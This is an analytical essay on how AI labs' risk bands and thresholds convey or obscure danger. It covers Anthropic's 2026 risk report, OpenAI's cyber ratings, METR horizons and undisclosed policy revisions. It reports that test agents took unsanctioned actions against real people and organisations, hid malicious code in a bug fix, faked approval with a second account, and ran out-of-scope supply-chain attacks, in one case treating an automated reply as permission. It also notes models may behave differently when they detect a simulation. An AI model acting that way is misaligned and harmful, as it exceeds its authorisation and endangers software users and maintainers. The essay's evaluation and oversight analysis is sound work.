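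A hospital might need to start patching its computers much faster once models can handle 16-hour tasks, a point they reach eight months after entering the band, halfway through it. If the hospital speeds up when models first enter the band, it does so eight months too early, and if it waits for the next label, it is exposed for eight months.

The hospital could make a better estimate if it knew when models entered the band and how fast they were improving, but growth rates are uncertain. If ability doubles every six months, models that entered at 4 hours reach about 10 hours after eight months. If it doubles every three months, they reach about 25 hours. The hospital's line falls between those two figures. One new measurement would settle the question better than projecting from the date of the last label.

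### Four risks, all rated "low"

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, 2026, covering events up to July 15. It has 186 pages and assesses four risks, all of which Anthropic rates "low". The ratings alone therefore give a reader no way to tell the four apart, though the reasons behind them are very different:

| Risk | How the rating changed | What the full text adds |
|---|---|---|
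| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Up from "very low" | Anthropic became less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests |
| Automated research | Unchanged, with less confidence | Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer register improvements |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic corrected February's "very low" | Safety filters had been off for a large group of users |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Unchanged, with substantial uncertainty | Models may already help relevant attackers significantly, but don't meet the threshold, which Anthropic had reworded |

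Although Anthropic raised the misalignment rating, it added, as The Next Web reports, that its own arguments "likely still support" the old one.

One of the incidents behind the change happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document, describes the most serious one. The agent opened accounts through an anonymity network, offered an open-source project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside it, and used a second account to make the fix look approved.

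Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of these runs when it chose the word "low". The commentary also notes that the incidents behind the new rating all occurred in a type of traffic that Anthropic's monitors sampled at a rate of only 0.2%. At that rate, a monitor would have about a 2% chance of catching at least one of ten isolated bad exchanges.

The same evidence could have supported other ratings. Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal messages, and its review described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Zvi would lean towards "medium", though he notes that no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium". He also argues that the total risk can't be "very low", because Anthropic rates one part of it, the risk from misalignment that someone causes deliberately,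 as "low".

The correction to the rating for known weapons concerned a gap in Anthropic's safeguards, not the models' behaviour. Anthropic uses automatic filters called classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters didn't run on traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less skilled attackers that its CB-1 threshold describes. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logs that would have recorded a problem.

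Anthropic later used another model to search what people had typed during those eleven months. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the others came from people Anthropic had asked to attack the safeguards. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the deliberate attacks, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, but after this discovery it also thinks other, similar problems are more likely to exist.

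Anthropic's February rating was too favourable because the company left the contractor platforms out of its assessment. Another developer checking for the same mistake needs to know about the setting that turned off both the filters and the logs, and a rating cannot include that detail.

Anthropic also gives some probabilities for novel weapons, and they show how wide a range of risk a single word can cover. As Zvi summarises them, each capable group has a 1% to 10% chance of trying to develop a weapon much worse than Covid-19. An attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successful group has a 5% to 20% chance per decade of using the weapon or releasing it by accident. For ten capable groups, multiplying the lowest figures gives a risk of about 1 in 20,000 per decade, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 50. These are also the lowest and highest overall estimates that Zvi quotes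 from the report.

The high figure is 400 times the low one. Zvi thinks even the high figure is too optimistic, partly because governments have run weapons programmes before and pathogens have escaped from laboratories. It is unclear how much of this danger Anthropic attributes to its models, so the figures don't define "low". But someone who disagrees with the figures can point to the step that seems wrong, which is much harder to do when the only information is the word "low".

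The blogger calls the risk labels "the least interesting content in the document" and recommends the descriptions of incidents instead. This is surely right for specialists, but even they can't read about one incident that the reviewing model judged among the most informative about alignment, because Anthropic redacted it entirely. According to the model's review, Anthropic could have published a less specific version.

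### Faster research, but not twice as fast

The August report also revealed a model that the public can't use. Anthropic calls it Model 2 and describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that staff use both models heavily for coding and other internal work. Model 2 hasn't been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests.

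One of the tests it did take, CoBench, requires a model to find the root cause of problems that came up inside Anthropic and that people have since solved. Mythos 5 succeeded on 50.3% of the problems and Model 2 on 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%, so Model 2 closed 36% of the gap between Mythos 5 and that level.

On Anthropic's general capability index, however, Model 2 is only about 1.5 points ahead, which Zvi equates with roughly a month of normal progress. Model 2 therefore looks like a small step on the index but a large one on CoBench. Oddly, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, beat Mythos 5 on CoBench with 54.8%, even though Anthropic had excluded the tasks Mythos Preview could already do reliably, which should have put it at a disadvantage. Publishing both results at least lets readers see that the evidence is mixed,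 whereas the rating for automated research was "low" both before and after Model 2.

Anthropic also has a yes-or-no threshold for this risk, which is met if AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. In August the company described its research as "significantly faster" but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, also reported that the threshold had not been met. Readers who already expected that result learned very little from the second report.

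Yet Anthropic estimated in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Simple arithmetic shows that this increase is compatible with the claim that progress hadn't doubled.

Suppose the 26% is a share of working time, Claude does it instantly, and the other 74% takes as long as before. A year's research then takes 0.74 years, so the pace rises by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. If Claude also helps people do the other 74% at 1.5 times their old speed, the year's research takes 0.74/1.5, or about 0.49 years, and the pace slightly more than doubles. A reader can't tell from the 26% figure alone which of these is closer to the truth.

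Both calculations are crude. Claude takes time to do its share, and a quarter of the work may not take a quarter of the time. Researchers who write code faster may still wait as long for computers to finish their experiments. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Still, the increase from under 1% to 26% is more informative than two reports of "not doubled", because it shows that the work is changing fast, though not how much faster the results are arriving.

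An estimate of the speed-up itself, with a range, would be more useful than either. METR's estimate for a later internal model, for example, ranged from below the threshold to above it.

How close the speed-up is to a doubling matters because Anthropic intends the doubling threshold as an early warning. Its most serious concern is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, producing the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale within a year. A government that needs a year to prepare would want to know about a speed-up of 1.5 or 1.8 times, and a report that changes only at 2 would leave it with less time.

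There were more signs of change after the February staff survey. By August, according to Zvi's reading of the second risk report, a substantial number of engineers were starting to think that Anthropic might be able to replace junior employees within several months. The company kept the rating at "low", but with less confidence.

### Inside "Critical"

OpenAI's move from High for GPT-5.6 Sol to Critical for GPT-6 Astra did reflect a big change in ability. AISI later tested both models, along with a newer one called GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The models had no passwords and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows computers. AISI had deliberately not planted a way in. Its results appear in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and in a report by Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2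 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*:

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful run | No successful run |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A reader who knew only that Sol was rated High and Astra Critical would have been right to expect a large difference between them. But the label can't show the next improvement, from the older Astra model to the newer one, and neither can the success rate, since both models succeeded every time. Only the time and cost figures show that the newer model was 2.8 times as fast and about 60% cheaper.

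That difference could change what a company needs to do. A security team that takes 24 hours to notice an intruder and cut off its access would interrupt a typical attack by GPT-6 Astra, but a typical attack by GPT-6.2 Astra would finish with more than eight hours to spare. Both models are in OpenAI's top band, so the team couldn't use the band to distinguish between them.

The figures need a lot of explanation, though. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for passwords. Nobody was watching the network for intruders. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to put behind another layer of defence. Unlike most real companies, the simulated one didn't rely on cloud services. The success rates are also uncertain because there were so few runs. Even 11 successes out of 11 are compatible with a true rate of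 about 72%.

The results may also understate what the models can do. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expects their true capabilities to be higher. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete the test. "15.4 hours" alone would therefore be a poor forecast of a real attack, but it is much better than the label for comparing two models under the same conditions.

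Some readers don't need the comparison. After the test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated, and to take old systems offline. Advice this general would be the same whether the median attack took 15 hours or 43. The "Critical" rating, published about three months earlier, might have been enough to support it.

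More detailed results can also show where a model improved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* divides its tests on real software and hardware by difficulty. Success rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on the easy challenges, and from 15% to 30% on the medium ones. The change should therefore worry a company with weak defences more than one with moderately good ones, which a reader couldn't tell from "Critical" alone.

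A capability band also leaves out how often a model attacks something without permission. Before Astra's release, AISI tested for supply-chain attacks in a simulation, with the model's cyber classifiers off. These attacks put malicious code into software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

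Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to specify that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked others. AISI considers the experiment's main weakness to be that models may behave differently when they notice signs of a simulation.

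However, OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, partly because of a simulation that used the company's internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour, while Sol received 73.

Astra therefore looks about half as bad as Sol in OpenAI's simulation and more than four times as bad in AISI's. Both results may be right, because OpenAI's tasks were ordinary office work, whereas AISI built its test around opportunities to attack. Astra may behave better most of the time but be more willing, or more able, to complete an attack when it has the opportunity. Calling either model "better aligned" means giving priority to one of these findings. A customer who wants help with routine programming might prioritize OpenAI's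 finding, while someone who maintains open-source software would care much more about AISI's.

### When an exact figure would mislead

METR estimates how long a task an AI model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to how long the task takes people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the horizon was "at least 16 hours", because it considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks.

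An invented example shows why. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of eight-hour tasks, and two different curves fit the rest of its results about equally well:

| Task length | Success on the steeper curve | Success on the flatter curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97% | 93% |
| 8 hours | 80% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 67% | 73% |
| **Length at which success falls to 50%** | **32 hours** | **88 hours** |

The two curves never differ by more than about six percentage points in the range the tester can measure. With only a few tasks of each length, chance could easily account for that difference, yet one curve gives a horizon almost three times as long as the other. A published figure of "88 hours" would mostly reflect the choice of curve. "At least 16 hours" is vaguer but describes what the test found more accurately.

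METR had a related difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, it estimated three incompatible values for the model's time horizon and warned that the figures weren't robust. If it had published only one of them, even the middle one, readers wouldn't have known that an equally serious analysis gave a different answer. Publishing all three and explaining why they differ is better for specialists. A headline writer with room for only one figure would do better to use a wide band that contains all three.

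A top-coded result can become less informative over time, as OpenAI's top band can. If the next three models METR tests all score "at least 16 hours", those results won't show how fast models are improving. But METR's limit comes from its tests, and it can raise that limit by adding longer tasks. OpenAI's top band groups models together even when testers have already measured a clear difference between them, as AISI did with the two versions of Astra.

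The information measure gives a rough rule for choosing between a band and a figure. An exact figure adds about log₂(*W*/*U*) bits to a band, where *W* is the band's width and *U* is the width of the uncertainty around the figure. The band from 4 to 64 hours is four doublings wide, so a figure uncertain by one doubling adds about two bits. A figure uncertain by four doublings or more adds essentially nothing, and its decimal places will probably mislead people. In that case a band is more accurate, provided it covers all plausible values.

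If the uncertainty crosses a boundary between bands, even a single band can be too precise. "High or Critical" would have described Astra in August better than either word alone, and OpenAI came close to saying this when it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical.

Anthropic's rating for misalignment is harder to judge by this rule because nobody has measured the probability of a catastrophe. A single figure such as 0.3% would imply more precision than anyone has, but Anthropic could give a range, as it did for novel biological weapons. A range as wide as 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 is unlikely to mislead anyone in that way.

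## Whether a band keeps the same meaning over time and between companies

Suppose a company releases four models that score 40, 55, 70 and 85 on a test of some dangerous ability. With a fixed threshold of 60, it reports "below", "below", "above" and "above", and readers learn roughly when the models gained the ability. If the company instead starts with a threshold of 50 and raises the threshold by 15 points before each later release, it can truthfully report "below" all four times, even though the last model scores more than twice as high as the first.

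A band therefore informs people only if its threshold stays fixed, or if they know when and how far it moved. They also need to know where the threshold is, because "below" an unknown threshold could describe almost any model. Whoever sets the threshold should have no stake in the result. A company that has to delay a product when a model crosses a threshold has a reason to look for faults in that threshold when a model gets close to it. Every developer has this conflict of interest, since each one writes its own framework.

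### OpenAI's "High" before and after April 2025

When OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025, it kept "High" but changed how it used the term. Under the earlier Beta policy, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated "medium" or lower with its safeguards in place. OpenAI now rates a model's capability without safeguards. The same model with the same safeguards could therefore have been rated "medium" in 2024 and "High" today, and a reader comparing the two labels might wrongly conclude that it had become more dangerous.

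When a model's rating rose from "low" to "medium", outsiders could see that it was getting closer to the point where OpenAI had to act, even if the lower levels played no part in the company's procedures. Outsiders now have to work that out from test scores.

OpenAI published a list of twelve changes with the new version. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared the old and new texts and counted 42 substantive changes, 30 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment. OpenAI's own account fully described 18 of the 42. One change it omitted is that compressed or retrained versions of a model below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, so a single "below High" verdict can cover a whole family of models.

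Meta made a similar change to its "high" level in 2026, but announced it clearly. Meta previously would not release a model at that level, but now it can if its safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. Its changelog gives both the old wording, "Do not release", and the new wording, "Deploy with mitigations", so a careful reader can take the change into account.

### Anthropic's numbered levels

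Anthropic built its first policy, in September 2023, around AI safety levels (ASLs), which it loosely modelled on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. At first, "ASL-3" could describe either a model or the protections around it. From October 2024 it described only the protections, as Anthropic explained in its changelog.

In the same revision, Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and keep running on their own into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would previously have needed stronger safeguards, but after the revision it would need only more testing while the company sped up its preparation of those safeguards. Anthropic had decided that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, didn't justify ASL-3 protections.

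Anthropic also changed what it promised to do at a threshold. In 2023 it committed to pause training or delay release whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements for a level. In October 2024 it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu could not find this change in the company's account of the revision. Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to delay its most capable models only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable one. It argues that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

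The February 2026 policy, version 3.0, also dropped numbered levels for future models. Anthropic had found a fixed list of controls for each level "overly rigid". It still uses "ASL-3" as a name for its existing protections. The same rewrite removed the thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons, as thezvi noted. If a later model report gives no verdict on nuclear weapons, that is because the policy no longer has a threshold for them, and readers can't take the omission as a sign that the model is harmless in that respect.

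### Two thresholds reworded in 2026

By August 2026, The Next Web reported, Anthropic had rewritten its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. The main steps were:

| Threshold | Date | What a model had to do to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | March 2025 | At the lower of two levels, fully automate entry-level AI research work |
| Automated AI research | February 2026 | "Compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
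| Automated AI research | April 2026 | The same, where "progress" means AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
| Novel weapons | February 2026 | "Significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing |
| Novel weapons | May 2026 | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |

The April clarification could raise the research threshold considerably for anyone who had taken "progress" to mean researchers' productivity rather than capabilities. Suppose progress in capabilities depends equally on researchers' work and computing power, so that multiplying researchers' output by *x* multiplies the pace of progress by the square root of *x*. A model that doubles their output would cross the threshold under the productivity reading, but it would speed up progress in capabilities only 1.41 times. To double that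 pace and cross the threshold under the capabilities reading, a model would have to quadruple their output. Anthropic wrote that it had always meant capabilities, and made the change because readers had pointed out the ambiguity.

The removal of the entry-level threshold is harder to treat as a clarification. On February 10, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 took effect without the threshold. A model that could do all of a junior researcher's work without doubling the pace of progress would have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one.

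Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case about the risks of misalignment. Under version 3.0, the company must discuss those risks in its regular risk reports, whether or not any model has crossed a threshold. The public now gets more regular information but no longer has the old threshold as a marker of progress.

The new wording for novel weapons could change the verdict on a real model. In June 2026, a few weeks after the wording took effect, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach the CB-2 threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That description is very close to the February wording, under which a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors.

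Mythos 5 might not have crossed the old threshold. The February example was a moderately resourced team, and a model might help a rich team more than a poor one. The old threshold also required weapons capable of far more damage than Covid-19, and in its remark about Mythos 5, Anthropic didn't specify how destructive the weapons would be. But under the February wording, a reasonable panel could have put the model on either side of the threshold, and the May wording makes "below" much easier to defend.

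Anthropic regards the new wording as a clarification of what it always meant. It explained this in the model report for Claude Opus 4.8, in a passage available in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks company policies. Anthropic says its reasons for placing earlier models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. This is probably right, since the new threshold looks harder to reach, and a model below a lower threshold is also below a higher one. But it doesn't show whether any model below the new threshold would have been above the old one, which readers need to know.

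Zvi finds the new definition reasonable as a main scenario but worries that it covers only one route to a weapon, replacing scarce experts. A model that let a team with its own expert work ten times as fast might never meet the definition. He now takes such policies "seriously" but not "literally", because he expects companies to adjust a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to act cautiously if a plainly dangerous model doesn't. If he is right, a verdict of "below" reflects the company's overall judgment more than the definition.

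Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two executives normally have the final word on whether a risk assessment is adequate, so they have a say in both the standards and whether an assessment meets them. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 of the policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are good enough.

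### Changes that companies don't announce

Readers can correct for a changed threshold if the company discloses the change. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often companies disclose such changes. The study covers the twelve developers that published frameworks after the Seoul summit and traces 710 commitments through twelve framework revisions at seven of them.

A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. For each one, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If the answer was yes, the change was announced. If the account named the commitment or its general topic but not the direction or substance,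 the change was partly announced. Otherwise it was silent. This gives two rates:

strict silent rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient silent rate = silent / all material changes

Companies published some account of what had changed in eight of the revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140, partly announced 134, and did not announce 118. The share of changes that went unannounced is therefore 64% if partly announced changes are counted as unannounced (the strict rate) and 30% if they are not (the lenient rate). The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of them.

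The changes most relevant to a band's meaning are the 60 that affected a threshold or trigger and came with an account. Their strict rate was 60% and their lenient rate was 18%. Companies seldom hid such a change completely, but they usually left readers to find out what it was.

Google DeepMind has changed what its threshold for automated AI research means. The threshold used to refer to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", and now refers to "historical rates", with no number. DeepMind's announcement described its definitions as "sharpened". The company also replaced "can or has been used" with "has been used", so a model that could speed up research but hadn't yet been used to do so would cross only the old threshold. xAI had required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, but replaced this with a general criterion of acceptable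 risk.

Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. On the strict count, companies failed to identify 70% of those changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. On the lenient count, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So companies mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but were vaguer about the first kind. Zhu draws no conclusion about their motives, and people who write changelogs may just be more eager to describe what they have added.

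These percentages are rough. Claude models did most of the first coding and all of the reliability checks, so Anthropic's models helped judge Anthropic's documents. No human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. Rechecking the disputed cases cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. Counting sections of a document instead of single commitments lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

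A redline, a copy of a document with every edit marked, removes much of the problem. Anthropic published one for its April 2026 revision and described the revision as two minor clarifications and some smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu found five material changes in it, four of which weakened a commitment. The redline shows all five. One of them affects which internal models a risk report must cover, and neither of the written summaries mentions it. Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0, its largest revision, in which Zhu counted 86 material changes.

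Redlines and changelogs are also of little use if the old text disappears. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so outsiders can't check its list of changes against the old text. Zhu also found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file but kept the same web address or version label. Two of the replacements contained material changes.

### "Reached", "treated as reached" and "cannot rule out"

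Even with a fixed definition, the same band can stand for different amounts of evidence. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could use a web browser and other software, as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it took the same approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI also treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology as a precaution. In cybersecurity, it first said it "cannot rule out" that the model was Critical, then classified it as Critical outright.

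"Reached" is a claim about what a model can do, "treated as reached" is a decision about safeguards, and "cannot rule out" describes the limits of the evidence. A company might reasonably not dwell on the difference, because all three may lead to the same precautions, but the public learns something different about the model from each.

An invented example shows how far the label can depend on the test. Suppose the threshold for High is a score of 60, and a company tests three models with different degrees of precision:

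| Model | Best estimate | Plausible range | Label if the company has to show the ability | Label if the company has to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 55–59 | Below High | Below High |
| B | 50 | 35–65 | Below High | High, as a precaution |
| C | 66 | 62–70 | High | High |

Model B is probably weaker than Model A, but it gets the higher label under the precautionary rule because the company tested it less precisely. Under the other rule, the poor test would have helped the company. The precautionary rule is safer, and it gives developers a reason to improve their tests. But someone who sees only "High" for Models B and C will think they are alike. And if the company later builds a model that really scores 66, the label won't change.

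A high score on a saturated test doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, so companies will rate more and more models High as a precaution, even if some of them would fail a harder test.

Companies don't always resolve this kind of doubt the same way. When Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its biological weapons threshold in 2025, it applied the stronger safeguards. When it had trouble ruling out that Opus 4.6 had reached the entry-level research threshold, it reported that the model had not crossed it. Rather than rely solely on that judgment, it also published a sabotage risk report, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In September, Anthropic reported "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the novel-weapons threshold. Under a strict precautionary rule, that uncertainty might have been enough to put the model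 in CB-2.

A developer could avoid the confusion by adding a few words to the band, such as "High, demonstrated" or "High, not ruled out". OpenAI explains in its reports which ratings are precautionary, but people can easily leave out that explanation when they repeat the rating in a headline or table.

### Ranking models from different companies

GPT-6 Astra is rated High but not Critical in biology, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is rated CB-1 but not CB-2. Each model has crossed its developer's first threshold but not its second, which does not necessarily mean that they are about equally dangerous without safeguards.

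OpenAI and Anthropic define their chemical and biological weapons thresholds differently. Each company's first threshold concerns whether a model helps someone with little training make a known weapon. OpenAI compares that help with the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's definition has no baseline year. Anthropic's February 2026 policy also required that the model help people "create/obtain and deploy" the weapon, whereas OpenAI refers only to creating it. The second thresholds differ more. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, but a model reaches Anthropic's CB-2 only if it can take the place of a rare expert.

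Three imaginary models show how the labels could diverge:

| What the model can do | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a beginner make a known weapon far better than the tools of 2021, but no better than other AI models available today | High | Unclear, because the definition has no baseline |
| Helps a beginner make a known weapon, but not use it | High | Below CB-1 under the February 2026 policy, but CB-1 under the shorter description in September's model report |
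| Enables a leading expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, but can't replace that expert | Critical | Below CB-2 |

A reader therefore can't rank Astra and Mythos 5.1 from their bands. Mythos 5.1 might be the more capable model, since a model could meet OpenAI's definition of Critical and still fall short of CB-2. Comparing them requires giving both models the same tests under the same conditions, but the two companies' main published results in biology come from different tests. The companies also apply different burdens of proof. OpenAI applies "High" as a precaution, while Anthropic simply states in its report that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities.

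The December 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues suggests that better definitions are scarce across the industry. The median company scored 17% on risk thresholds. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. A developer that wanted to improve its thresholds would find few good examples to copy, perhaps because the methods are still immature.

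Stelling and colleagues scored policies more on whether they contained a commitment than on how good it was, and they acknowledge that their scoring was partly subjective. Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its 34% score doesn't apply to the current version.

Risk bands are also hard to compare because several companies judge their risk relative to their competitors'. If one company loosens its standards, others may do the same, and each could report that it adds little to the existing risk. Their labels could all stay the same while the total risk increased.

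### When a threshold should move

Developers reply that they can't set good thresholds years in advance. Anthropic argues that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that tests chosen too early may miss new risks or set off alarms too soon. Its 2023 threshold for self-copying supports this. If Anthropic had kept it, the company might have guarded against an ability that it no longer considered dangerous enough at that level to justify the effort, and readers would have taken a crossing too seriously.

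This is a good argument for revising thresholds. Zvi accepts it, and points out that if companies could never relax a rule, they would never dare to make a strict one. But he thinks they should need much stronger reasons to relax one than they do now, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold. Anthropic says the old numbered levels did push it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

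A company that revises a threshold honestly would first tell readers what changed. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. The company would then give its reasons in enough detail for an expert to dispute them. When Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold, it published a redline, but the only reason on its policy page is that the new version would "better track the threat model of concern". That doesn't explain what was wrong with the old threshold, or why help that falls short of replacing an expert should no longer count.

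The company should also rate its current models under both the old definition and the new one. If a model gets the same rating under both, the revision made no practical difference to that model. If it was above the old threshold and is below the new one, readers can see that its label changed because the definition did. Anthropic could have done this for Mythos 5 in a sentence or two. Sometimes the old tests will have become too easy to determine a rating, and the company could report that instead.

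Anthropic's new definition took effect on May 26, and its verdict on Mythos 5 followed in June, so the company may already have had some of the model's test results when it revised the threshold. There is no evidence that those results influenced the wording. Anthropic could remove the doubt by applying a looser threshold only to models it has not yet begun to test, but it would then have to keep an imperfect rule for one more release.

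## What readers understand from bands, words and numbers

Even a well-defined band, honestly applied, may be of little use to the public. A disclosure is usable if readers understand it correctly, decide something differently because of it, and the company changes its behavior in response. Suppose the head of IT at a hospital reads that GPT-6 Astra is "Critical" in cybersecurity. If she thinks this means OpenAI has lost control of the model, she has misunderstood the rating. If she understands it but patches her computers no faster than before, it has made no difference to the hospital. If she and other customers ask hard questions about OpenAI's safeguards before they renew their contracts, OpenAI has a new reason to improve those safeguards.

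Much of the evidence on these questions comes from other fields, where researchers have had longer to study how the public understands grades and warnings.

### What "very unlikely" means to readers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, describes probabilities in words, much as Anthropic describes risks. Unlike Anthropic, it publishes a table of what each phrase means. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested four of these phrases on volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each volunteer read 13 sentences taken or adapted from an IPCC report. For each sentence, they estimated the probability the authors meant and gave the lowest and highest values that would fit.

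One group of 65 people saw only the words. Another group of 67 could open the IPCC's table at any time by clicking a button. The last two columns show how many people in each group gave a range that fell entirely within the official one:

| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Correct with words only | Correct with the table available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
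| Unlikely | Below 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

The test is strict, since someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 2% to 12% would fail it. But in both groups, about half the people gave a range entirely above 10% for that phrase. Some of them may have struggled with the sentences more than the phrase. The researchers had introduced a double negative into a sentence about heat waves, so that it was "very unlikely" that they would *not* become more frequent.

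*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later and much larger test, a survey of almost 11,000 people in 17 languages, which produced the same pattern. One group read the IPCC's sentences and had its table defining phrases such as "very likely". The other group saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Verma, Howgego and Padma report on the news site SciDev.Net that 27% of the first group understood the phrases as the IPCC meant them, compared with 40% of the second.

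Most of the errors were towards the middle of the scale. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives the public's average reading of "very unlikely" as 41% and of "very likely" as 62%. These averages may overstate the typical reader's confusion. When the right answer is below 10%, almost every mistake is too high, and a few people who misread a sentence and answer 90% will raise the average a lot. Budescu also suspects that some people let their own opinions about the climate influence their answers, even though his team asked them not to.

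IPCC authors disagreed about whether to change the format. Shreekant Gupta thought the panel should consider the results carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need, because policymakers from 195 countries had attended the launch of the latest report and none had seriously objected to the wording. That isn't strong evidence that they understood it, because people tend to assume that everyone reads a phrase like "very unlikely" the same way they do. The policymakers could have interpreted it differently from one another without anyone objecting.

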